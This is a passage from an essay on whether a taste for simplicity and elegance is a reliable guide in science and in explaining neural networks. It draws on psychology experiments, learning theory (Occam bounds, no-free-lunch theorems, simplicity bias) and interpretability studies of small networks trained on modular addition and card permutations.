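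Scientists disagree about how far to trust beauty. *A Beautiful Quest*, from CFCUL, a centre for the philosophy of science in Lisbon, reports that an international team surveyed 3,442 physicists and biologists in the United States, Britain, Italy and India, and interviewed 215 of them. Most considered beauty neither a reliable guide to truth nor a danger to science. USC Dornsife's *Beauty in Science* reports that 27% of those surveyed agreed that beautiful mathematics is a guide to truth, while 34% disagreed. More also disagreed (39%) than agreed that elegant theories are more likely to be correct.

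Taste also varies by field. Nick Spencer (2023), of the think tank Theos, reports that physicists more often associated beauty with symmetry and simplicity, and biologists with complexity, though both groups valued elegance and hidden order. Aeon's *How the search for beauty drives scientific enquiry* describes how physicists in particular use such qualities as guides to truth. It isn't obvious whose taste suits neural networks, because a network is a mathematical object, but training shapes it through many small adjustments, somewhat as evolution shapes an organism.

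These surveys record what scientists believe about beauty, not how often their sense of it is right. A scientist who says in a survey that elegance proves nothing may still spend years on an elegant idea. The respondents were physicists and biologists, so their answers are only indirect evidence about AI researchers.

### What the aesthetic induction implies for AI

McAllister's theory predicts that AI researchers will come to find large general methods beautiful once those methods have succeeded. Two remarks suggest that this is happening, though they don't establish a trend. Statistical language models once seemed crude even to the people at IBM who built them, and at least one interpretability researcher has since come to see fitting the bitter lesson as part of a method's aesthetic appeal. Sutton fits the theory less well, because he liked search and learning for their simplicity long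 before they succeeded.

According to Kuipers, a feature that accompanies all the increasingly successful theories in a field would count against the aesthetic induction if scientists did not come to find it beautiful. In AI, model size may be such a feature. If researchers still find billions of unexplained parameters ugly after many more years of success, then success does not shape taste as strongly as McAllister thinks.

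If McAllister is right, the history of AI discredits one canon, the preference for programs built from experts' concepts. It does not show that every canon will fail, just as the failure of circular orbits did not show that planets have no simple orbits. It also does not show that the newer taste for scale is reliable, since that taste could also outlast the conditions that produced it.

There is a more direct reason to doubt researchers' taste in explanations of networks, and it would apply even if hand-built AI systems had not lost. McAllister argues that taste becomes informative through long experience of which theories succeed. Mechanistic interpretability is a young field with few thoroughly confirmed accounts of large models, so its researchers have probably brought much of their taste from mathematics, physics or programming. Even if that taste served them well there, they have had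 little chance to adjust it to networks.

### Preferring one cause to two

In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, the psychologist Tania Lombrozo (2007) measured the preference for simple explanations by asking people to diagnose sick aliens. An alien's two symptoms could come from one disease that always causes both, or from two diseases that cause one each. Lombrozo measured simplicity by the number of causes, so the single disease was the simpler explanation. Other things being equal, people preferred simpler explanations and more probable ones. She then set simplicity against probability by telling participants how common each disease was.

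Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 of 750 aliens have the disease that causes both symptoms, and that 225 have each of the other two diseases. The chance of having the first disease is 50/750, or 6.7%. If the other two occur independently, the chance of having both is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. Having both is therefore about 1.35 times as likely as having the first, and anyone who still chooses the single disease as the explanation is giving simplicity extra weight.

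Lombrozo's participants gave simplicity extra weight. They tended to accept the two-disease explanation only when it was about four times as probable as the simple one. Some who chose an unlikely simple explanation later overestimated how common its disease was, because their choice had distorted their memory of the evidence. But participants could overcome the preference when the probability information clearly favoured two causes.

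Lombrozo concludes that people use simplicity to estimate how probable an explanation is when they lack clear information. Guessing this way may be sensible at first, and theorists have offered formal justifications for it. But people were wrong to keep relying on simplicity once they had frequencies that made it unnecessary.

Later experiments suggest that people do not always favour simplicity. *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* (2017) found that people judge simplicity mainly by counting the causes that are themselves unexplained, so an explanation with many steps can seem simple if they all follow from one starting point. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* tested 544 adults, who strongly preferred one cause to two when explaining two independent effects. The preference was modest when two causes had to act together to produce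 a single effect, and it reversed under a third arrangement. Johnson, Valenti and Keil, in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, propose that people take simplicity as a sign that an explanation was probable to begin with, and complexity as a sign that it fits the evidence closely. If so, an intricate diagram of a network's circuits could impress researchers too much, just as a one-line summary could.

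Psychologists can work out the right answer in the alien experiments with a short calculation, so they can measure how far people depart from it. Researchers studying a large model have no table of how common each kind of mechanism is. They also have weeks instead of minutes, can run further tests, and have colleagues who may try to prove them wrong. The experiments make it plausible that researchers initially favour one mechanism when there are two, but they don't show how often that preference affects published results.

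### How explaining can hide exceptions

Joseph Williams, Lombrozo and Bob Rehder (2013) studied what happens when people try to explain what they are learning. In two experiments, one about artefacts and one about people, participants learned which items belonged to which category. Some had to explain why each item belonged to its category, while others only studied the items. A broad pattern fitted every item for some participants but had exceptions for others, who had to learn those exceptions individually.

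When a general pattern had exceptions, the participants who explained learned less well. Trying to explain had made them look for a pattern, and they held on to it when it failed. The same habit often helps people learn, because it leads them to patterns that do hold.

Williams and colleagues chose which participants had to explain, so the difference in learning came from explaining itself, not from traits of people who like explanations. Their result is therefore more worrying for interpretability than the alien diagnoses, because explaining is most of what the field's researchers do. A researcher who names a neuron after the examples that activate it most strongly is also looking for a pattern, and may not examine the weaker activations that don't fit. But the participants studied small sets of items for a few minutes, and nobody had asked them to look for counterexamples. A research group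 that tests its labels on randomly chosen inputs has a protection against missing exceptions that the participants lacked.

### The feeling of understanding

People also judge an explanation by whether it makes them feel they understand. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked people, at first graduate students at Yale, to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. After writing out, step by step, how some of the devices worked, the participants rated their understanding lower. The drop was much smaller for facts, such as the capitals of countries, and for procedures, such as how to bake something. People were therefore especially overconfident about mechanisms, which interpretability tries to explain.

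The philosopher J. D. Trout argued in the same year that the feeling of understanding often comes from overconfidence and hindsight, and so is a poor sign that an explanation is accurate. Rozenblit and Keil's results support him only in part, because their participants overrated their own knowledge but had not accepted a false account of how a zip works. Writing out the steps was enough to make participants less confident, which suggests an easy remedy.

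In a related experiment, Deena Weisberg and colleagues (2008) gave good and bad explanations of psychological findings to ordinary adults, students taking a neuroscience course, and neuroscience experts. Some explanations had an added, irrelevant sentence about the brain. This sentence made bad explanations more satisfying to the ordinary adults and the students, but not to the experts.

That is encouraging about expert judgement, but these experts were assessing claims in an established field and knew enough to see that the extra sentence was irrelevant. Specialists in neural networks have less settled knowledge to draw on, and may be more like the students when they look inside a new large model. Psychologists could test this with small networks whose workings are known because someone set the weights by hand. They could show interpretability researchers true and false accounts of these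 networks, ask how satisfying each one is before the researchers test any of them, and see whether the true ones score higher.

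## What theory says about simple and complex explanations

Lombrozo's participants still favoured the simpler diagnosis even when she told them how common each disease was. Statistical learning theory is the mathematics of when a rule that fits past examples will also fit new ones. It describes a situation where a shorter explanation does deserve more trust, though neatness has less to do with the reason than one might expect.

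### Description length and the Occam bound

Anyone who tries enough rules will find one that fits by luck. If 1,000 people each guess ten coin tosses at random, there is a 62% chance that at least one of them gets all ten right, but that person is no more likely than the others to get the next ten right.

A rule's description length is the number of bits needed to write it down in some agreed code. Few rules have short descriptions, because there are only 1,024 strings of ten bits, compared with about a million of twenty. Someone who finds a ten-bit rule that fits the data has chosen from a small pool, so the fit is less likely to be luck.

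Learning theorists turn this into a guarantee called an Occam bound, after Occam's razor. Suppose that each rule answers yes or no, and that somebody tests the rules on n examples drawn independently from the same source as all future cases. A rule's training error is the share of those examples it gets wrong. Its true error is the share it would get wrong in the long run. The derivation has three steps:

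1. For a single rule chosen in advance, the probability that the true error exceeds the training error by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). This is a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality.
2. To cover all the rules at once, divide a total risk of failure, d, among them. A rule with an L-bit description gets the share d × 2^(−L). If no rule's description is the beginning of another's, the shares add up to no more than d.
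3. Set e^(−2nε²) equal to d × 2^(−L) and solve for ε.

With probability at least 1 − d, every rule then satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √[(L ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / 2n]

For 100,000 examples and d = 0.05, the margin added to the training error is:

| Description length in bits | Margin |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.19 |
| 100,000 | 0.59 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.86 |

An error rate can't exceed 1, so a margin of 1.86 is useless. The million-bit rule may still be excellent, but its success on these examples guarantees nothing about its error rate on new ones.

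Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, explains that the bound can be applied to a neural network by training it, measuring its training error, compressing it, and using the compressed file's size as L. He cites a related calculation for a network with millions of parameters that sorts small photographs into ten categories. The calculation showed, with at least 95% probability, that the network's true error was at most 16.6%. A network can therefore be simple enough for a useful guarantee even if no reader would recognise it as simple.

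The bound also applies to a person's account of a network, if the account is scored against the network's answers instead of the correct ones. Suppose a 1,000-bit account, about the length of one long sentence, is precise enough to predict a network's yes-or-no answers, and it predicts 98% of 100,000 of them correctly. Then, with 95% confidence, it will mispredict the network's answers on no more than 8% of further inputs from the same source.

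But researchers can do much better by running the network on fresh inputs. If they settle on an explanation before the test, they are no longer choosing from a pool, so L drops out of the formula. With 100,000 fresh inputs, the margin falls to 0.004, regardless of the explanation's length. Brevity is therefore valuable here mainly when fresh tests aren't available, so it matters little to researchers who can run the network they study.

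### The choice of code

The bound favours rules that are short in the chosen code, and almost any code will do. Before seeing the data, someone could give a one-bit name to a very complicated rule, and the bound would give that rule as strong a guarantee as any other. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, credits the computer scientist Judea Pearl with noticing this in 1978. Pearl wrote that simplicity was "only incidental to the analysis", because any collection with the same number of rules would give the same result. The guarantee does require people to choose the code before they see the data, because otherwise they could give the one-bit name to whichever rule happened to fit.

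A description that is short in some code may be unreadable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat explanations as a kind of compression, while noting that a zip file is shorter than the original but doesn't help anyone understand it better. Stockfish's handwritten formula, by contrast, was long but readable.

Sterkenburg thinks that theory supports a preference for simplicity, but only among whole families of rules. The standard measure of a family's complexity, the VC dimension, is the largest number of cases for which the family can produce every possible pattern of answers. Straight lines drawn across a page can separate three suitably placed points in every possible way, but can never do so for four, so their VC dimension is three. Wavy lines of the form sin(αx) have only one adjustable number, α, but their VC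 dimension is infinite because they can produce every pattern of answers for any number of suitably placed points. A family with an elegant formula can therefore be as complex as possible by this measure.

If a family's VC dimension is low enough for the amount of data, the training errors of all its rules are probably close to their true errors. To get this assurance, researchers have to start with a restricted family or penalise rules from richer ones. In a sequel, Sterkenburg (2026) defends penalising rules from richer families against the philosopher John Norton, who holds that appeals to simplicity only stand in for facts about the subject being studied. If Norton is right, preferring simple rules is sensible only where the truth is simple. Sterkenburg replies that it is a good strategy even where the truth is complex, because it allows complexity only as the data justify it. He concedes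 that the theory doesn't determine how to order the families from simple to complex.

Norton and Sterkenburg are partly answering different questions. A researcher who first tries to explain a network with one mechanism, and adds a second when tests require it, is following Sterkenburg's strategy and doesn't have to believe that the network is simple. Believing that it is simple requires evidence about networks, as Norton would insist.

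### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s show that if every possible pattern is equally likely, no learning method does better on average than any other on cases it hasn't seen. A preference for simple patterns then helps no more than a preference for complicated ones. For example, if a function assigns yes or no to each of four inputs and a learner has seen the answers for three, two functions fit those answers, and they disagree about the fourth input. Averaged over all sixteen possible functions, every method is right about the unseen input half the time.

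The no-free-lunch theorems, which average a learner's performance over all possible functions, rule out a purely logical defence of simplicity. They don't show that the preference for simplicity fails in practice, because almost all of those functions are patternless lists of answers that nobody tries to learn. The data researchers do use, such as photographs and sentences, is full of regularities.

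Wilson notes that people have often used the no free lunch theorems to argue for specialised methods. They reason that if no method works everywhere, designers should consult experts and build in assumptions suited to each problem. Sutton says this practice keeps losing to general methods. Wilson observes that the field has moved from features designed by hand, through networks specialised for images or text, to transformers for nearly everything. He argues that real data tend to have short descriptions and that neural networks tend to be biased towards functions with short descriptions, so one broad bias suits many problems. If he is right, general methods won partly because they have a built-in bias towards simplicity.

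### Networks that favour simple functions

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, 2018) argued that many networks are exponentially more likely to compute simple functions than complex ones. The evidence came from a small model system and larger networks that classify images. But researchers could not easily change the strength of this bias, so some other property of the networks might have explained their success.

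Mingard, Rees and colleagues found a way to change how strongly a neural network favours simple functions, which they describe in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025). Their networks took seven bits as input and gave one bit as output. There are 128 possible inputs, so each function can be written as a list of 128 zeros and ones, and there are about 3 × 10³⁸ such lists. They measured a function's complexity by how far a standard compression method could shrink its list. They set a network's weights at random 100 million times and recorded which functions it computed.

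The number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so a function picked at random from all of them will almost certainly have no pattern. In the ordinary network, each extra bit roughly halved the probability that the network would compute any particular function. The two effects cancelled out, so the network was about as likely to compute a function from one level of complexity as from another.

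Drawing the random weights from a wider range weakened the bias. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times more likely than the average function, but that was not enough to offset the huge number of complex ones. Mingard and colleagues trained both kinds of network on 64 of the inputs until they made no mistakes, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set. The network with the stronger bias made far fewer errors when the target function was simple, but both did badly when the target was very complex.

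In another experiment, the researchers discarded every learned function above a set level of complexity. When the limit was lower than the target's complexity, the networks usually couldn't fit the training data. Results were best when the limit exactly matched the target's complexity, which a designer would not normally know. Raising the limit further made little difference to the strongly biased network. A preference for simplicity therefore worked about as well as a well-chosen limit, and it didn't require anyone to choose one.

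These networks were tiny, and a list of 128 bits is very different from a conversation. The evidence for large models is less direct. Wilson cites Goldblum and colleagues, who found that larger language models have a stronger tendency to generate sequences with short descriptions.

"Simple" in these experiments also describes the list of answers, not the arrangement of weights that produces it. Mingard and colleagues' network had more than 13,000 weights, and a very regular list of answers could come from weights with no visible order. A learning method can therefore have an elegant bias and learn a simple function even though the inside of the network looks disordered.

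### Double descent

As a model grows, its error on new cases often falls and then rises, but it may fall again if the model keeps growing past the point where it can fit the training data perfectly. Researchers call this double descent. Textbooks used to warn about the rise, saying that a model with too many parameters would fit the noise in its training data and do badly on new cases. Wilson traces double descent back at least to 1989 and reproduces it in both an image network and a simple linear model.

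Once a model can fit the data perfectly, many settings of its parameters do so, and the training method determines which one is used. For example, if the only requirement is that two parameters add up to 2, then 1 and 1 work, and so do 101 and −99. A method that favors small parameters will choose the first pair, which makes the output far less sensitive to small errors in the inputs. Adding parameters creates more bad solutions, but also more good ones like 1 and 1. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) likewise attributes the second fall in error to well-chosen inductive biases, which are a learning method's tendencies to select some solutions over others that fit equally well.

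Wilson illustrates the point by fitting a curve with terms up to x¹⁵, which can bend through almost any small set of points. He added a penalty that grew with the power of x, so that the fit would use the higher terms only if the data required them. The penalised curve did as well as or better than both a plain quadratic and an unpenalised curve with the same terms, over a range of sample sizes and target shapes.

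The number of parameters is therefore a poor measure of a trained model's complexity. Wilson reports that larger networks can even take up less memory than smaller ones when both are compressed after training, though he calls the reason an open question.

He also cites a 2023 result about the symmetries Sutton told researchers to leave out. Vision transformers lack convolution's built-in assumption that position doesn't matter, but Gruver and colleagues found that, once trained, they can respect that symmetry even more closely than convolutional networks, whose processing introduces small distortions. Removing this elegant idea from the design was therefore no evidence that it was a bad description of what the networks learned.

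A bias towards simplicity can also lead a network to the wrong answer. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a trivial solution to a problem that has puzzled engineers for decades probably relies on a superficial cue. For example, a network might recognise cows by the grass they stand on. It would pass every test on photographs from the same collection but fail on a cow at the beach. The Occam bound does not rule out this failure, because it applies only when new cases come from the same source as the old ones. People explaining a network should be similarly wary of a one-line account of an ability that nobody managed to program by hand.

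### A terabyte and a paragraph

Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that an advanced model's weights fill terabytes, and they doubt that anyone could distil its behaviour into less than a kilobyte, about a paragraph of text. They add that if someone could, developers could probably have made the model far smaller.

A terabyte is 8 trillion bits and a kilobyte is 8,000, so a one-kilobyte paragraph would be a billion times shorter than a terabyte of weights. There are at most 2^8,000 different kilobyte paragraphs but 2^8,000,000,000,000 different terabyte files. Whatever the code, each paragraph can describe only one file, so a terabyte file picked at random almost certainly has no paragraph-long description.

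Trained weights are not random. AlphaZero's 22 million parameters would fill about 88 megabytes at four bytes each, but a fairly short program could reproduce them exactly. It would need to contain the rules of chess, the training procedure and the number used to start the random number generator, and the hardware would have to do its arithmetic in the same order every time. Reading this program would explain almost nothing about how AlphaZero plays. The program would also take hours to run on thousands of processors, so a model with a short description doesn't necessarily take less computation to use. Language models have no equally short description, because the program would have to include the training text.

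What a network does can also be much simpler than the size of its weights suggests. At four bytes a weight, the network in Mingard and colleagues' experiment takes up more than 50 kilobytes, while a table of everything it does takes up 16 bytes. Nobody can write out such a table for a language model, but the example shows that file size alone doesn't determine how long a description of a network's behavior has to be.

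Hendrycks and Hiscott make a stronger argument by quoting the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in a 2018 interview that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, someone would have solved the problem ages ago. Decades of failed attempts are good evidence that no paragraph-long explanation could cover the whole skill. But a narrower question, such as why a network mistakes shop mannequins for pedestrians, might have a one-sentence answer.

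An explanation may also leave some errors unexplained. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a maxim from Dmitry Vaintrob that one can only ever interpret a network "at a given scale of precision". In information theory, describing 1,000 patternless yes-or-no answers takes 1,000 bits if every answer must be right, but only about 531 if 10% may be wrong. Tolerating that much error roughly halves the description, and any further shortening has to come from regularities in the behaviour.

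Hendrycks and Hiscott object that compression discards rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a short explanation as a safety guarantee, because an explanation that is right about 99.9% of requests could miss every request on which the model does something harmful. The objection is weaker against a researcher who wants to understand one mechanism and says where the explanation stops applying.

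Weights can be redundant too. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves note that models often keep much of their behaviour after researchers remove entire layers. This redundancy means the weights can be compressed, but not by a factor of a billion. Even if someone could shrink a terabyte of weights a thousandfold without changing what the model does, the result would still be a million times longer than a paragraph.

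Physics gives more reason to hope for simple explanations. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, yet Boyle's law says that halving its volume at a fixed temperature doubles its pressure. The law works because pressure is an average over many similar collisions, but it can't predict the path of a single molecule. A network's average error might follow a similarly simple law, but its answer to a particular question may depend on a few specialised parts, whose effects don't average out.

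Hendrycks and Hiscott would accept much of this comparison. They recommend studying networks from the top down, as meteorologists study weather without following each molecule. They object to building up an explanation from individual neurons and circuits, so a short high-level law would be a success for their approach.

Potts answers the broader claim that good models must be uninterpretable by comparing AI with biology. He says networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists are not discouraged. Networks are easy to experiment on, which helps researchers catch false explanations but doesn't make the true explanation any shorter.

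### Breiman and Rudin

The statistician Leo Breiman claimed in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001) that accuracy and simplicity usually conflict. He compared decision trees, which reach an answer through a short series of questions, with random forests, his own method of letting many trees vote. He gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. Norvig borrowed Breiman's division of statistics into two cultures, and Hendrycks and Hiscott cite the paper as an early argument for opaque models over neat formulas.

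Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, disputes that the conflict is general. Breiman himself had noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and Rudin argues that if there are enough of them, some are probably simple. Suppose, for example, that one model in 1,000 is simple, that 5,000 models are accurate, and that simplicity and accuracy are unrelated. The chance that none of the accurate models is simple is then 0.999^5,000, or under 1%.

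Rudin's best-known example is predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again. A list of three rules based on age, sex and earlier offences was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts have used. In problems like this, each column of the data already means something to a person, unlike a single pixel in an image. The accurate models of images may all be complicated, in which case the calculation fails because it assumes that simplicity and accuracy are unrelated. Breiman and Rudin can therefore both be right about different problems.

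Rudin argues that people making high-stakes decisions should replace an opaque model with a simple one, rather than try to explain the opaque one afterwards. If a simple model is equally accurate, that doesn't show that the complicated model works the same way, since two models can produce the same output in most cases by different methods. Her argument supports preferring simple systems where they are available, but it gives no reason to trust a simple explanation of a complicated system.

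### A physics of training

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* looks for elegance in how networks learn. It proposes a "learning mechanics", modelled on branches of physics, that would predict broad statistics of training and performance. Its aims include simplicity and insight, as well as quantitative predictions that experiments can prove wrong. It argues that the theory should leave out most details, because a map as detailed as the world would be useless.

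Its optimism rests partly on how much researchers can observe. They know the network's design, the data, the error score and the rule for updating the weights, and they can record every weight at every step. But these parts interact in complicated ways. Researchers have still solved some simplified networks exactly, and have found that others become easier to analyse as their layers grow infinitely wide. They have also found similar behaviour across networks with different designs and tasks.

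Scaling laws are the best-known short laws in this field. Ho and colleagues' formula, for example, gives a language model's loss from its number of parameters and the amount of training text. If the exponent on the number of parameters is 1/3, each eightfold increase in the model's size halves the part of the loss that comes from its limited size. So a few fitted constants can summarise the performance of models with billions of parameters, and developers use such formulas to decide how large a model to train.

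The paper lists scaling laws alongside those of Boyle and Kepler. Kepler's ellipses described the orbits decades before Newton explained them, and scaling laws may be at a similar stage. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, cautions that a scaling law may summarise behaviour without giving a complete causal mechanism. A scaling law also predicts only an average, so it would not distinguish between two models that had the same loss but had learned different facts or reached the same answer in different ways.

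If learning mechanics succeeds, it will be important evidence for the taste for compact theories, in the very field that Sutton's lesson is about. Even then, a particular network might not have a compact description. Newton's laws are short, but they don't give us a short description of the Earth's coastline. The paper accepts a division of labour in which learning mechanics is the physics of deep learning and mechanistic interpretability is its biology.

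### Explanatory optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think interpretability depends on an unproved assumption, which they call the principle of explanatory optimism. Its strong form is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable kind of intelligence, and its weak form is that they can understand most of it.

The principle would be false if networks relied heavily on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which matter to a network's behaviour but which people could not understand with any amount of teaching or translation. A concept that is merely unfamiliar doesn't count. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard the weak form of the principle as essential, and say that a convincing case against it should lead interpretability researchers to consider changing direction.

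They offer no argument that either form is true. The phrase "of a suitable kind" is a placeholder for a class of intelligences that they leave others to define. The idea comes from an analogy with computers, any of which can simulate any other if it has enough time and memory. Similarly, a mind that can explain some things might, with enough help, be able to explain anything a comparable mind can. But nobody has shown that explanation works like computation in this respect, and following each step of a simulation is not the same as understanding the whole.

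Explanatory optimism is also a much weaker claim than people with a taste for elegance would like. The strong form allows people as much time as they need, along with notes and other tools. An explanation that filled a library would satisfy it, as long as people could understand what they read. The principle could therefore be true even if Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that no paragraph-length explanation is adequate.

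AlphaZero provides a little evidence on both sides. The grandmasters' improvement suggests that people can learn at least some of its unfamiliar concepts. But Schut and colleagues filtered out many candidates beforehand, so no one tried to learn those. Some may have been alien concepts, and others may have been accidents of the search method rather than concepts.

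## Tests of neat explanations on single tasks

Explanatory optimism is easiest to test on very small networks, because researchers can run them on every possible input and compare their answers with those predicted by an explanation. Mathematical tasks suit this work well because people already know several ways to solve them and may recognise one inside the network.

### Numbers as angles

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock, where four hours after 10 is 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add modulo 113, where sums wrap around at 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised those pairs but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it became almost perfect on pairs it had not been trained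 on. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

Nanda and colleagues worked out that the network was treating numbers as angles. The method is easiest to follow on a 12-hour clock, where each hour covers 30°. To add 10 and 5:

1. Turn each number into an angle, here 300° and 150°, and record its cosine and sine.
2. Combine these to get the cosine and sine of the total angle, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. The total is 450°, which points the same way as 90°.
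3. Score each possible answer by the cosine of the gap between its angle and the total. The gap is zero for 3, so 3 gets the highest score, which is 1.

With 113 numbers spaced around one circle, the right answer would score 1 and the next number 0.998. The network widened this gap by using five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On a circle with frequency k, each number lies k/113 of a turn beyond the one before. If all five circles counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the next number about −2.

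Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network. Deleting any of the five frequencies from its output made its predictions much worse, while deleting everything else improved them, cutting the loss by 70%. The outputs of 433 of the 512 neurons in the main layer closely followed a formula with a single frequency, and replacing them with the formula raised the loss by only 3%. When the researchers kept only the part of that layer's activity that the account left out, the network did worse than random guessing.

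This is about as well as any elegant explanation has done. Judging by its layer sizes, the network has about 227,000 weights, while the explanation takes a few lines and five numbers. The explanation also let Nanda and colleagues see progress that the network's answers didn't show. They tracked the five frequencies during training and saw the circular method form gradually while performance on new pairs was still poor. Performance improved suddenly later, as the network shed its memorised answers.

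### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that some networks place numbers on circles but do not add the angles. They called this method the pizza and Nanda's method the clock. A pizza network takes the midpoint between the two numbers. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 10 and 5 and the midpoint of 1 and 2 lie on the same line through the centre, because both pairs add up to 3. Each answer has its own line, so the network can get the answer from the slice of the circle where the midpoint falls.

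Taking midpoints fails for opposite numbers such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. The numbers 10 and 5 are not quite opposite, but their midpoint is still only about a quarter of the way from the centre to the edge. A pizza network should therefore be less confident when the two numbers are far apart on the circle, while a clock network's confidence should not depend on the distance between them.

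Zhong and colleagues checked this on a network that adds modulo 59. They had fixed its attention so that it could not easily do the multiplication that the clock's second step requires. For one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the network's scores, and the clock formula explained 75%. An ordinary transformer behaved more like a clock. As the researchers strengthened attention, networks switched fairly sharply from the pizza pattern to the clock pattern.

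The clock formula was wrong about this network but still explained 75% of what it did, so a researcher without a rival formula might have been satisfied with it.

Many of the trained networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task passed a strict test for circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. The rest arranged numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless describes circular structure as a "robust empirical regularity" across studies of this task. The strict test would have rejected networks with slightly imperfect circles, which may explain part of the disagreement. Researchers also tend to analyse the networks they can understand.

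### One algorithm for both

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that clocks and pizzas are versions of a single method, which resembles an ancient result called the Chinese remainder theorem. Suppose a number below 15 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 4 when divided by 5. The first remainder means the number is 2, 5, 8, 11 or 14, and the second means it is 4, 9 or 14, so it must be 14. Mathematicians call each of these two lists a coset.

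McCracken and colleagues at first expected networks to learn exactly this whenever the modulus could be split into factors. The networks often learned one frequency that matched a factor and others that matched none, and the neurons for both kinds behaved alike. The researchers therefore proposed a looser hypothesis, that each neuron responds to a band of neighbouring points on its circle, which they call an approximate coset. One band leaves many possible answers, but only the right answer lies in the bands from every circle. They proved that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and networks trained on a wide range of moduli followed that prediction closely.

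In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues re-examined networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In the layer where the two methods should differ, the supposed clock network had the same disc-shaped pattern as the pizza network. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the two designs were almost indistinguishable. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

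So the account changed twice in under three years. It kept the circles, the small set of frequencies and the cosine scores, but not the original explanation of the middle step, in which the network combines the two numbers. Nanda and colleagues' deletions had tested the frequencies and the output thoroughly, but a network with a different middle step could have passed the same tests.

None of these changes made the account less elegant. The latest version covers more networks, partly because it does not specify how the weights carry out each step. It also does not explain why networks differ in how many frequencies they use. Networks with one hidden layer and no learned table for their inputs use all the available frequencies, which number about half the modulus. McCracken and colleagues do not know why adding a layer or a learned table cuts this to a handful.

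Part of any one network's description also looks accidental. The general method has a short description, but nobody could deduce the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 from it. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), frequencies compete within each neuron during training, and the neuron's random starting weights determine which one dominates. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) finds that, in networks that add modulo 31, changing the learning rule can spread a network's reliance over more frequencies.

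### Shuffling five cards

There are 120 ways to reorder five cards, and doing one reordering after another always gives another of the 120. These reorderings form what mathematicians call a group. The numbers in modular addition also form a group, so a method that worked for every group would provide a single explanation for both.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed one. They used representation theory, a branch of mathematics that stands in a matrix, or grid of numbers, for each operation, so that multiplying two matrices matches doing one operation after the other. Their account has three steps:

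1. Look up the matrices for the two operations, ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. Score each possible answer c by multiplying ρ(ab) by the matrix that undoes c and adding up the diagonal of the result. The total is largest when c is the right answer.

For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and the method becomes the clock. In a network trained on reorderings of five cards, two sets of matrices explained 84.8% of the variation in the scores. Discarding the other 15% did not worsen the network's performance.

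Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment and reached "completely different conclusions". They found no matrix multiplication. By their account, the neurons sort reorderings into cosets, which here are sets that share a simple property, such as moving card 1 to position 5. Suppose the first reordering moves card 1 to position k, and the second moves the card in position m to position 5. Together they move card 1 to position 5 only if k and m are the same. A neuron can detect this by giving each position a different number and subtracting m's number from k's, which gives zero only when the positions match. Twenty-five such facts, one for each pairing of card and position, are enough to identify the answer.

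Both accounts could fit the same measurements because any quantity that depends only on where one card goes can be written, apart from a constant, in terms of one of Chughtai and colleagues' two sets of matrices. Both accounts therefore predict that this set will appear throughout the network, and deleting everything else leaves either mechanism intact. Stander and colleagues say that it took extensive effort to understand why the two interpretations diverged, even in such a simple and well-understood setting.

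### Turning an explanation into a proof

If two explanations both look convincing, researchers need a stricter test. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues proposed testing whether an explanation could shorten a mathematical proof that a network gets at least a certain share of its answers right.

The networks picked the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are about 16.8 million possible inputs. Running a network on all of them proves its exact accuracy without any understanding of how it works, but takes a lot of computation. Understanding the network allows a shortcut. These networks attend most to the largest number and copy it, so a proof can check how attention increases with size and how reliably the network copies each number, without trying every combination.

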